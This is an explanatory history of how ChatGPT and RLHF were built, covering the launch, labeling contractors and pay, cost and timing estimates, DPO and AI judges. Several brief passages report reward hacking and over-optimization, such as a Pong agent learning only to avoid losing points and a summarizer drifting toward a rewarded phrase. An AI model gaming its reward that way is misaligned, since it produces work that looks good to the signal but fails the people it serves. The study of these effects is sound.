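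In mid-November, Schulman chose November 30 as the release date. Most of the system already existed. The team canceled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the remaining time on red-teaming, or trying to provoke a system into harmful or embarrassing behavior. OpenAI seems to have applied its usual standards and done some extra testing. MIT Technology Review wrote that the company did nothing different to prepare this release because it considered the standards set for earlier models sufficient, but in the same article Leike mentions additional red-teaming by staff and outside groups.

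Agarwal said the team did not see ChatGPT as a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5 was already available and produced the same kinds of unwanted output. Schulman worried most about invented facts. He told Heaven that in limited evaluations the models had seemed "a bit more factual and safe" than others, which was enough for the team to proceed. OpenAI's launch post includes no results from these evaluations.

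The decision to release ChatGPT was still uncertain the night before. Mark Chen, later OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on OpenAI's podcast (2025) that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, had asked the model ten hard questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable. The team had also discussed whether two more weeks of training would improve the model. Turley was glad they hadn't waited, because they learned more from users' reactions.

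The team kept the first version small. It lacked features such as a history of past conversations, which was the first thing users asked for. Until about a day before the launch, the team planned to call the product "Chat with GPT-3.5". Turley expected to look at the data after the holidays and then shut the service down.

In an internal poll, most employees predicted that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and colleagues laughed off a suggestion of a million. Willison (2023) quotes another account, in which employees bet on the number of users in the first week and the highest guess was 100,000. The two accounts may describe different events, or someone may have misremembered the million. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, at least ten times what nearly everyone at the company had expected. After two months it had more than 30 million.

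Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours. According to Turley, OpenAI ran short of graphics processors and database connections because it had not prepared to run a popular product. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4, according to Business Insider. The shortage of servers suggests that OpenAI probably had not been holding back a product it believed in.

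### Where the ten months went

These accounts allow a rough estimate of how long each part of the work took. The periods overlap, so they don't add up to ten months.

| Work | Time within the ten months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3.5 | A few weeks at most | OpenAI says it ended in early 2022 |
| Developing the chat model | Most of the period | Schulman's recollection |
| Trying out consumer products | About two months, probably from August or September | Turley's recollection |
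| Testing with friends and family | A few months before the launch | Schulman's recollection |
| Preparing the release | 10 to 14 days | Turley and The Verge |

The final preparations took between 3% and 5% of the 307 days. Reinforcement learning may not have taken much longer. If PPO needed about one-sixtieth as much compute as pretraining, as it had for InstructGPT, machines that could pretrain the base model in three months could have completed a PPO run in a day and a half. PPO uses hardware less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the speed the run would have taken about two weeks. OpenAI repeated the training several times and must have had failed runs too, so all the runs together could have taken a couple of months.

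That leaves a large part of the year for writing conversations, ranking answers, examining results and deciding what to change. Nobody involved has said how the team divided its time among these tasks, when the trainers began, how quickly they worked, or whether the researchers ever had to wait for them. The period when people "forgot about" chat could have lasted two weeks or two months.

If "a few months" of testing means three, friends and family were using early versions of the chatbot by about the end of August. So perhaps six or seven of the ten months went into making a chatbot good enough to give to other people, and three or four into improving it, testing it and deciding what to do with it. OpenAI was still improving the chatbot in the later months. Schulman said that OpenAI combined the instruct and chat data after the excitement over GPT-4, and the launch post describes this merged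 dataset. The version that friends tried first was probably not as good as the one released to the public.

By August OpenAI had GPT-4, a stronger base model than GPT-3.5, but it chose to launch ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. The delay was therefore not due to waiting for a stronger base model.

### Interface, free access and the model

Several of ChatGPT's builders think the model was not the main reason for its success. Leike told Heaven that the model was not fundamentally more capable than earlier ones, and Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no large difference. They thought it had changed in how easily people could use it. Turley told Rachitsky that anyone could have built something similar with the GPT-3.5 model in the API, and that ChatGPT would have taken off even if it had been slightly worse. He considered the free access and the simple interface "very consequential".

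Their position carries some weight because researchers usually have more reason to exaggerate the importance of their new model than that of its interface. OpenAI also had not aimed any of its earlier language models at the general public. People could open an account and try the Playground, but they had to know it existed, and the text-completion models there still worked better with careful prompting.

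However, the model and the interface are hard to separate. A chat window is useful only if the model keeps track of earlier messages, answers in the right role and stops when it has finished. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on conversations to make it do this. Fedus was careful not to describe the model as a major advance, but he told Heaven that the conversational data had turned out to have "a big positive impact". Schulman thought that text-davinci-003 in a chat window would have come fairly close to ChatGPT, but he considered it worse on facts and at recognizing its own limits. He also told Manke that ChatGPT may have been just good enough because it made up facts slightly less often than its predecessors. Benchmarks could easily miss a difference like that, but users who notice false statements in the first five minutes may never return.

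The trial with friends and family is hard for either side to explain. The testers had a chat window, free access and a model close to the final one, yet 90% of them did not use it daily and none raved about it. Perhaps a few dozen testers were too few to include many of the people who would love it. Schulman suggested another reason, that people got ideas for using ChatGPT from friends who showed them what they had done with it. In the days after the launch, Schulman's Twitter feed filled with screenshots of conversations. A private test could not produce this effect, however good the model was.

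Galactica was also open to the public and lasted only briefly, so public access isn't enough by itself. But it was a different kind of model, and Meta presented it as a scientific tool, so people judged its errors more harshly than those of a "research preview". The best test of Turley's claim would have been to release text-davinci-002 in a free chat window in the summer of 2022, but no company did so.

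When Turley said "anyone", he also overlooked the cost. Developers paid OpenAI for the text its models produced, so a startup offering a free chatbot would have owed OpenAI more with each new user while earning nothing. Gaining a million users in five days could have ruined it. OpenAI could bear such losses for a while, but demand soon became a problem there too. Turley said the company introduced subscriptions, at $20 a month from February 2023, mainly to turn away people who were less serious about using the product.

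In an interview after he left OpenAI, summarized in *John Schulman*, Schulman said that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. They would have needed to know a great deal in advance, including that it was worth trying. Schulman told Patel that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him in 2019, and that he redirected his team to language models only after GPT-3.

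## The labeling workforce, 2019 to 2022

Every project described so far relied on people hired to write, rate or compare outputs. If a shortage of good human judgment held the method back, the laboratories should have had trouble finding, paying or supervising these people. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic published about their labelers, including for OpenAI's 2017 project with DeepMind. Agreement is measured between two labelers, except at Anthropic, which compared its workers' choices with those of its researchers.

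| Project | Labelers and vendor | People | Labels | Agreement | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and robots, 2017 | Contractors, vendor unpublished | Unpublished | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Freelancers from Scale AI | Unpublished | Up to 60,000 choices per model | 38% for style, 46% for summaries (best of four) | Unpublished |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Contractors from Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge | At least 36 | 64,832 comparisons | 72% | By the hour |
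| WebGPT, 2021 | Contractors from Upwork and Surge AI | 56 | 21,548 comparisons, 6,209 demonstrations | 73% | By the hour |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | About 40 | 33,207 ranked prompts, 12,725 example answers | 73% | Unpublished |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | About 30 regular workers, plus others | 162,000 comparisons | 63% | By the task on Mechanical Turk, by the hour on Upwork |
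| ChatGPT, 2022 | Trainers, vendor unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The table leaves out LaMDA and Sparrow, whose workers also rated replies or reported broken rules, which makes their totals hard to compare.

The agreement rates come from different tests. When Stiennon and colleagues compared labelers with researchers, they left out cases where someone had no preference. Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. Anthropic's 63% comes from about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspect that these were unusually hard, because their reward model also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

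More labels can make up for lower agreement as long as the mistakes are random. If two people each pick the better answer with probability p, independently of each other, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% therefore means that each is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% means about 75%. At the lower accuracy, averaging out the mistakes takes between two and two and a half times as many labels. Anthropic deliberately made roughly this trade, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller dataset with more checking. But adding labels doesn't correct a mistake that most labelers share, such as the preference for copied sentences in 2019.

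### What the vendors sold

The vendors came from different businesses:

- Scale AI, founded in 2016, first labeled images and sensor data for makers of self-driving cars.
- Upwork is a marketplace where clients hire individual freelancers.
- Lionbridge was a translation company that also sold training data for AI.
- Surge AI, founded in 2020, specialized in labeling text.
- Sama employed people in East Africa to label images and moderate online content.

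In 2019 OpenAI bought finished labels from Scale AI, which recruited the freelance labelers and decided which ones to keep. From 2020 OpenAI instead paid for labelers' time and supervised them itself, using vendors mainly to find them.

Image labeling usually has right answers. A vendor can hide questions with known answers among the real ones and drop workers who get too many wrong. There is no known answer to which of two summaries is better, so Scale had to adapt its system, as Ziegler and colleagues describe:

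1. OpenAI supplied written instructions and between 50 and 100 example choices.
2. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers, who then answered a large number of questions.
3. Scale kept the questions on which several of them agreed and used these as its test questions.
4. Freelancers received a mixture of test questions and real ones. The share of test questions depended partly on how confident Scale's system was in that person's work.

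A question on which several trusted people agree is probably easy. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of how well someone judges close comparisons, which were common because the real questions often compared similar outputs from a single policy.

The team had first tried scores from 1 to 10, which were even harder to check. Ziegler and colleagues found that when most scores were 7 or 8, a freelancer could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy, presumably by giving nearly everything a 7 or something similar.

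The published number of labels also understates the work involved. Freelancers answered test questions, and Scale threw away the labels of people who failed. Scale's customers, including OpenAI, saw neither the test answers nor the discarded labels. In a short training run, these could easily outnumber the labels that OpenAI used, though in the longer runs their number was modest.

### Why adding people was slow

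New labelers took up researchers' time before producing anything useful. The 2020 labelers practiced on comparisons that the researchers had already made. The InstructGPT team screened candidates and kept rewriting its instructions, both because labelers found them confusing and because the researchers were still working out what they wanted to measure.

Contractors for WebGPT watched a video, read a detailed document and completed a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers also did about 100 tasks themselves for every labeler to repeat. Nakano and colleagues report that a comparison took about 10 minutes, so 100 comparisons would take nearly 17 hours.

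At that pace, WebGPT's comparisons took about 3,600 hours. Its demonstrations, at 15 minutes each, took another 1,550. Five of the 56 contractors provided about half the data. If they also worked about half the hours, each of the five worked over 500 hours, and the other 51 averaged about 50. Seventeen hours of shared tasks would take up about a third of a 50-hour contractor's time, so it was more efficient to keep a few good people for a long time than to add many new ones.

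OpenAI kept the InstructGPT labeling team to about 40 people because it wanted close contact with contractors who did the work full-time. Some of them had experience, since six of the 36 contractors whom Stiennon and colleagues thank by name also appear in the InstructGPT acknowledgments. At Anthropic, about 20 people produced 80% of the early data. The drawback of such small teams is that one person's habits can strongly affect the data. Each of WebGPT's five busiest contractors, for example, supplied about a tenth of its data.

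The researchers also had to agree on what they wanted. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries independently, pairs of researchers agreed 65% to 80% of the time, depending on how hard the comparisons were. After they discussed cases, they agreed about 95% of the time. A vendor could supply more labelers, but the researchers had to resolve these disagreements themselves. Written rules can convey only part of what researchers decide, so labelers also need examples and answers to their questions.

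### Pay and conditions

None of the papers gives its labelers' wages in dollars. Christiano and colleagues' figure of $36 for five hours of labeling is an estimate based on the US minimum wage. Anthropic paid the workers who labeled data for its 2022 assistant more than California's minimum wage. One model was slow to answer because it generated several replies before choosing one. Workers were paid by the task, so waiting reduced their earnings, and Anthropic raised their pay after they pointed out the delay.

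Mechanical Turk generally paid much less. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) cites earlier research that put the average wage there at $3.13 an hour and the median at $1.77, with 95% of workers earning less than their local minimum wage. Many workers thought tasks should pay $15 an hour. The wage figures cover all kinds of work on the site, so they do not show what Anthropic's workers earned.

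Paying by the task also affects the labels, because it rewards speed. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. Workers on Mechanical Turk were much faster and produced about 80% of the data. The team used only Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had the site's "master" qualification, after spot checks suggested that the wider pool gave considerably worse data.

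Of the 19 labelers who answered OpenAI's InstructGPT survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and two were neutral. Most WebGPT contractors also said that they were paid fairly and enjoyed the work, though a significant minority found it repetitive. These answers are weak evidence about conditions, because OpenAI ran both surveys and could end the labelers' contracts, and the WebGPT survey excluded anyone who had completed fewer than 32 tasks. People who disliked the work may already have quit. In the WebGPT survey, Nakano and colleagues also asked whether contractors had found shortcuts for working faster, which would have been a useful question in 2019.

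### Toxic text in Kenya

About three dozen Sama workers in Kenya did a different job for OpenAI. They read passages of text and labeled the kinds of harm they contained. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of these passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail. Time magazine described the work in January 2023, in Billy Perrigo's article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*.

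OpenAI used these labels to build a filter that detects toxic text. The filter later became part of ChatGPT, so ChatGPT depended on this labor too. But the workers did not compare answers, and their labels did not train the reward model, so their pay is not evidence of what the people who ranked answers for InstructGPT or ChatGPT earned.

The companies disputed parts of the account:

- Time reported that workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50. Sama said that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered benefits, infrastructure and its other costs.
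- Workers said that they had to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70.
- The workers interviewed described lasting psychological harm and said that the counseling was inadequate. Sama said that they could see licensed therapists individually or in groups.
- OpenAI confirmed that the work had contributed to its filter, but said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

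Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate pilot project. Some of the images fell into categories illegal in the United States. OpenAI attributed this to a miscommunication and said it had not wanted such material.

Karen Hao returned to the story in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), interviewing former Sama workers about how the work had affected their health and families. Much less is known about the people who compared answers. Lambert wrote in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the collection of preference data was still among the most opaque parts of the method in 2026. No open model had been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

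### The price of 60,000 comparisons

Was labeling the bottleneck? Ziegler and colleagues thought that data quality limited their results, and Stiennon and colleagues called their own data collection expensive compared with earlier work. A rough estimate shows how expensive it could have been. For N comparisons that take m minutes each, at an hourly wage w,

cost = N × (m/60) × w × (1 + h)

where h is the extra cost of training, repeated questions, discarded labels and the vendor's margin. The table takes N as 60,000 and h as 0.5. The wages of $15 and $30 are also assumptions, since the laboratories did not publish theirs.

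| Type of comparison | Time for each | Hours before extras | Cost at $15 an hour | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari clips | 4 seconds | 67 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| Short summaries | 2 minutes | 2,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| Longer answers (assumed) | 5 minutes | 5,000 | $112,500 | $225,000 |
| Answers with sources to check | 10 minutes | 10,000 | $225,000 | $450,000 |

The time per comparison matters most here because it varies by a factor of 150, while plausible wages vary by a factor of two or three. The figure of two minutes for short summaries is a low estimate based on the 2020 project.

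If a graphics card sustains 30 trillion operations a second and rents for $1.50 an hour, pretraining GPT-3 would cost about $4.4 million and InstructGPT's largest PPO run about $72,000. The labels could easily cost more than the PPO run, but even the most expensive case in the table is only about a tenth of the pretraining cost. A laboratory that could afford the base model could therefore afford the labels, though a university group might have been unable to afford either.

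Skilled labelers were not especially scarce, at least for these tasks. The WebGPT project needed people who could judge long answers on unfamiliar subjects, and its contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree. OpenAI started with 10 people from Upwork and found another 46 through Surge AI. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT labelers hired without the screening test agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened labelers did.

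Expert knowledge was harder to buy, so researchers designed tasks that needed less of it. WebGPT's contractors judged whether a claim was supported by a reliable source or was common knowledge, not whether it was true. Even this took seven steps, in which labelers marked the support for individual claims and rated several qualities before giving a final verdict. The reward model learned only from the verdict, because adding some of the other ratings did not make it significantly more accurate. Much of the 10 minutes therefore went into steps meant to make the labeler think carefully.

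The remaining constraint was attention, especially the researchers' own. Two researchers who each spend half their time on labelers for a year cost $300,000, assuming annual salary and overheads of $300,000 per researcher. That is more than the labelers cost in all but the most expensive case in the table. A laboratory also could not quickly hire more people who understood the project well enough to do this work.

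In the 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues routinely judged their models' outputs themselves, but they still failed to catch the copying shortcut when using live labeling. They were also uneasy about publishing their own judgments.

Researchers did not supervise labeling closely enough in 2019, and this was probably the main obstacle to good summaries that year. But labeling is a poor explanation for the whole delay before ChatGPT. Within a year, OpenAI had a much better labeling operation, at a cost that was small for a company training large models. Anthropic then built a good assistant with lighter supervision and lower agreement on the labels, which suggests that OpenAI's degree of control was helpful but not essential.

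### Buying comparisons in 2026

By 2026 money had become a larger part of the problem. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The vendor delivers such an order in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer should expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. Vendors are short of people and favor large or famous customers. Laboratories have to book work in high-demand areas such as mathematics and programming weeks ahead. Buyers also need researchers who can test each batch quickly, or the data become outdated before anyone uses them. Many new teams avoid human comparisons and use feedback from AI models or ready-made reward models. Laboratories still pay people for comparisons, but much of the other human work now goes into writing prompts and into problems at the limit of what the models can do.

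## Continuous or batched labeling, and the time a round takes

In 2017 and 2019, labelers judged outputs while the policy was still training. OpenAI's language-model teams switched to batches in 2020 to get better labels and simpler debugging, though the change also had a drawback. Vendors now deliver comparisons in weekly batches.

With batched labeling, the reward model stays fixed for a whole training run. It is most out of date at the end of the run, when the policy's outputs differ most from the ones people judged. The Pong agent that learned only to avoid losing points was an extreme case.

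Live labeling keeps the reward model up to date, but it depends on when people work. Hopper, one of the simulated robots in the 2017 experiments, made irregular progress, which Christiano and colleagues attributed to one contractor who departed from the usual labeling schedule.

The reward model most needs labels for the newest policy's outputs, but people also judge those least consistently. In the 2020 summarization project, agreement was about 65% when the weakest labelers compared two summaries by the same trained policy, and about 85% when the best labelers compared a supervised model's summary with a human-written one.

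### The length of one round

A batched round takes, in days,

T = sampling + N × m / (60 × L × h) + checking + reward-model fitting + policy training

where N is the number of comparisons, m the minutes each one takes, L the number of labelers and h the hours each of them works per day.

Each comparison of Atari clips took 3 to 5 seconds, so one person could label 5,500 of them in 4.6 to 7.6 hours. The agent needed about a day of training anyway, so live labeling added no time as long as that person was available when the system needed labels.

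Summaries take much longer to judge. Wu and colleagues timed their labelers, many of whom had also worked on the Reddit summaries. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries took another 1.5, so a single comparison took about 4 minutes. That is double the low estimate used for costs above, but it is reasonable for the Reddit project because its posts were nearly as long as the book passages. At 4 minutes each, the project's 64,832 comparisons would have taken about 4,300 hours, which is consistent with the "thousands of labeler hours" that Stiennon and colleagues reported.

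The table shows an example round of 10,000 comparisons for a 6.7-billion-parameter model. It assumes 20 labelers who each work five hours a day, and 64 graphics cards that each sustain 30 trillion operations a second.

| Step | Basis | Days | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 20,000 summaries of up to 48 tokens | Under 0.1 | More compute |
| Labeling | 667 hours of work, 100 hours a day | 6.7 | More labelers |
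| Checking | Two researchers each repeat 200 comparisons and discuss the disagreements | 2 | Neither |
| Fitting the reward model | Ten trial runs on 65,000 comparisons | 0.2 | More compute |
| Training the policy | 320 GPU-days, as in 2020 | 5 | More compute |
| Total | | 14 | |

Ten trial runs is a conservative estimate, since the 2020 team tried at least seven learning rates and three to ten random starting points.

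Doubling the number of labelers would save 3.3 days, and doubling the number of graphics cards would save 2.6. With ten times as many of both, the round would still take 3.2 days, and checking would take up nearly two thirds of that time. More researchers could speed up the checking, but they would first have to agree on what makes a good summary.

If people labeled during policy training instead, the two longest steps would overlap, and the round could take as little as 6.7 days. The cards would be idle for a quarter of that time for lack of labels, and the checks would come too late to keep bad labels out of training. In this example, batching adds about a week to each round. A laboratory can recover some of that time by having labelers judge an older model's outputs while the new policy trains, but those labels are a round out of date.

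At 14 days a round, collecting the 65,000 comparisons from 2020 would take about three months. That could explain a good part of the year between OpenAI's first and second attempts at summaries, but only a small part of the five and a half years between the Atari agents and ChatGPT.

### Weekly batches at Meta

Anthropic trained new models about once a week in 2022, and Meta followed a similar schedule for its chat model, with many more labels. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1.4 million comparisons, collected in weekly batches. Lambert puts the number of batches at 14. If a comparison took 4 minutes, each batch of about 100,000 would have required about 170 people working full time for a week. The labelers also wrote the prompts, so the real number of people was probably higher.

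Meta chose this schedule because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on the outputs of a newer policy. It collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of tuning. It took the two answers in each comparison from different versions of the model so that they wouldn't be too alike. This mattered because the helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of the choices that labelers had marked "significantly better" but only 55% of those they had marked "negligibly better" or unsure.

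Old data was still useful. Meta kept about 1.5 million public comparisons available for training its reward models and saw no harm from them, although most compared answers that people had written on Stack Exchange. When Meta trained the third version of the policy only on answers sampled from the second, the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta also trained later versions on the best answers from all earlier ones, which fixed the problem.

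The successive versions improved, but this is weak evidence that the freshness of the labels helped. The amount of data also grew each week, and Meta added PPO only after the fourth version. Meta did not train a comparison model on the same number of labels on older outputs.

### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023, researchers found a way to skip both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019: π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through the derivation. Solving the formula for the reward gives

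r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the usual loss gives

loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred) / ρ(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / ρ(rejected)))

The policy now acts as its own reward model. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14. The policy then in effect predicts a 53% chance that a person would choose the preferred answer over the rejected one. To raise that prediction to 73%, training would have to increase the ratio between the two probabilities about 22,000-fold.

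DPO takes roughly as much computing as fitting a reward model. In the timing example, it would cut the round from 14 days to about nine, nearly all of them spent on human work. Faster training makes the wait for labels a larger share of the round.

DPO can also train on comparisons between any model's outputs, so a developer can download a finished dataset and train on it once, which is a return to offline collection. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how a policy trained this way behaves on unfamiliar inputs and how over-optimization would show up in it.

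Meta used DPO for its next generation of models but kept buying labels. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds and collected new comparisons in each. It trained its reward model on all the comparisons so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. A reward model is useful even with DPO because it can score new outputs at almost no cost, while without one, a person or some other judge has to compare each new pair of answers.

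### Fresh outputs and fresh labels

Later studies often call training "online" when the policy learns from its own latest outputs and a fixed reward model scores them. No one adds new labels during this training, so the human labels are as old as in offline training.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training using the same loss and the same human comparisons. In offline training, the policy learned from the outputs that people had labeled. In online training, the policy produced new outputs, and a preference model fitted to those labels chose between them. Another preference model, used in place of people, judged the final results. On all four datasets, which included OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's conversations, online training reached a higher peak performance, and it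 generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The team had tuned the offline runs more thoroughly, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the gap.

Tang and colleagues then tested several possible causes. Neither the greater variety of online outputs nor the quality of the offline ones convincingly explained the gap, and larger policies did not close it. The offline policies were better at picking the preferred answer from a given pair but worse at writing answers. Offline training improved when the dataset resembled what the starting policy would write. These results come from a simulated setting with models that were not the best of their time.

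In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often the policy needs new outputs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how many training steps passed before the latest model wrote new answers. The table shows the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to judge answers to general instructions, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems.

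| New outputs | AlpacaEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

The mathematics results help separate the effect of old outputs from that of old judgments. A program checked each answer against the known solution, so the scoring could not become outdated. Offline training still fell 5 points behind, so outdated outputs do some harm on their own.

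Updating every 10 steps worked nearly as well as updating at every step. The instruction runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, so the model could write new answers about 150 times. Most human labeling projects had only a handful of rounds, though Meta's had 14. The result therefore supports short batches but provides little evidence about keeping a reward model fixed for a whole run.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated rounds of training in which a simulator supplied new judgments. Over-optimization tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences. With some choices of starting point for each new policy, however, training often failed to recover from over-optimization in an early round. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem in 2021 when training a model to summarize books. When they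 started a new round from the previous trained policy, the model came to favor summaries that began by saying that a character "reflects", so they went back to starting from a supervised model.

The most direct test of live labels comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in four ways:

- Offline, with all judgments on the starting model's outputs.
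- In rounds of 25,600 judgments, with a new reward model and policy after each round.
- Live, with small updates to both models after every 64 judgments.
- Live, with the system also choosing the pairs from which it expected to learn most.

All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The last one needed fewer than 20,000 judgments to match offline training on 200,000. At 4 minutes each, that would save about 12,000 hours of work. Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving at a million judgments, but they got that figure by extending a fitted curve well past their data.

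To choose a pair, the system wrote 16 answers to a prompt and used 100 small networks attached to one reward model to predict which answer in each pair people would prefer. It then asked people to compare the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, for instance, this method favored comparing "positive" with "Neutral" over comparing two ways of writing "positive". Christiano and colleagues had tried the same idea with three networks in 2017 and found no clear benefit.

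In earlier versions of live training, performance collapsed after a number of updates. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented this.

The judgments came from a simulator, a large reward model trained on real human feedback. It answers immediately, and its judgments don't suffer from fatigue or shortcuts, as people's can. Collecting 20,000 judgments in groups of 64 takes about 310 updates. If 64 human labelers were always available and each took exactly 4 minutes, the labeling would take about 21 hours. It would take longer if their speeds varied, because each update would have to wait for the slowest labeler. The experiment is strong evidence for using fresh judgments, but it leaves out the quality problems that led OpenAI to use batches.

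### Judgments written by AI

A model that judges replies immediately can supply training data for a real product, as well as stand in for human labelers in research. For assistants, this approach began with Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022. A model compared two replies against a short written list of principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harm. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. One of Anthropic's four stated reasons for the method was speed, since changing the training objective would otherwise require new human labels.

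In the timing example, a model that takes one second per comparison would judge all 10,000 in under three hours, or in minutes if several copies run at once. The round would shrink from 14 days to about seven with PPO, and to just over two with DPO, nearly all of it spent on checking. Researchers would still have to find out whether the model's choices match what they want, and a mistaken principle would affect every label.

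How often AI judges agree with people depends on the judges' training data and on how different the answers are. The larger reward model of 2020, trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, agreed with labelers on 66.5% of news summaries, about as often as the labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). In 2023, GPT-4, given only a short question as its prompt, matched 58.6% of Meta's helpfulness labels, while Meta's own reward model matched 63.2%. Meta's model had the advantage of training on the same kind of labels, and GPT-4's 2023 result is a poor guide to how current models would do.

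AI judges can also differ. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, one version of GPT-4 gave the policy with constant updates a win rate of 83%, and a later version gave it 60%. Both rated offline training far lower. But on a second benchmark, the older judge rated DPO above another online algorithm, and the newer judge reversed the order. Such judges are probably reliable for detecting a large improvement, but using them to choose between two good models is riskier.

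Some tasks don't need people to judge preferences. Lambert gives the example of asking for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, where a program can check which answer followed the instruction. Correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems can also serve as preference pairs.

Laboratories still buy human comparisons for qualities that no program can check, though outsiders don't know what mix of human and AI judgments the leading laboratories use. A typical contract lasts six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. If the buyer's training system isn't ready by then, the buyer has to keep collecting comparisons of outputs from models it doesn't trust.

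Products can also collect preference labels from their users. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and image generators record which of several pictures a user picks. These choices concern the current model and arrive continuously without a labeling contract. But nobody trains or screens these users, and the star ratings from eBay shoppers showed that such feedback can be of little use.

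## How much depended on the base model

Fresher labels can save weeks in each round, but no labeling schedule helps if the model never writes anything worth choosing. People often say that RLHF had to wait for better base models, which can mean several things:

- The policy has to produce good answers some of the time, because training reinforces only what the policy already does.
- The reward model has to understand the text it scores.
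- The finished product has to know enough to be worth using, however well it behaves.

A model could meet one of these conditions years before it met the others.

### Evidence from the cases

Agents trained only on human comparisons made no progress in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge because they never did anything worth rewarding. GPT-2 could already write cheerful sentences, and it learned to write them more often from 5,000 human comparisons. However, it rarely wrote a summary that was both original and accurate.

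Training can in theory make very rare behavior common, but only if labelers see enough of it first. Suppose good answers score one point higher than everything else and β is 0.1. By the formula for the ideal policy, complete training multiplies the odds of a good answer by e^10, or about 22,000. A kind of answer that the starting model gives once in 100,000 attempts would then make up 18% of its output. For each of the main summarization models of 2019, labelers saw 240,000 summaries (60,000 choices among four), which would include only two or three of this kind. A reward model can't learn much from two or three examples. If good answers turned up once in 100 attempts, the labelers would see 2,400. The result therefore depends on how often the starting model gives good answers on a particular task, and the model's size is only one influence on that.

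Two results with 1.3-billion-parameter models also count against a simple size threshold. Labelers preferred summaries from the 2020 model to those the posters had written, and they preferred outputs from the InstructGPT of that size to those from a GPT-3 more than 100 times as large. The summarizer and the small InstructGPT were only 1.7 times the size of the GPT-2 used in 2019, though they had learned from more text and had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The small InstructGPT was trained against a 6-billion-parameter reward model, so its success is little evidence of how small a reward model can be.

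There is fairly strong evidence that a reward model needs to understand text. In 2019, no reward model for news summaries came close to matching human ratings without the pretrained network BERT. In 2020, doubling a reward model's size helped about as much as tripling the number of labels it was trained on. But the reward model doesn't have to be as large as the policy, since one with 6 billion parameters was good enough to train the largest InstructGPT model.

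More than 300 applications were using GPT-3 before it had any training on human feedback, while the excellent Reddit summarizer of 2020, which was trained on feedback, remained a research result. Anthropic found that RLHF lowered small models' benchmark scores and raised those of large ones, so a small assistant would also have lost some of its limited abilities.

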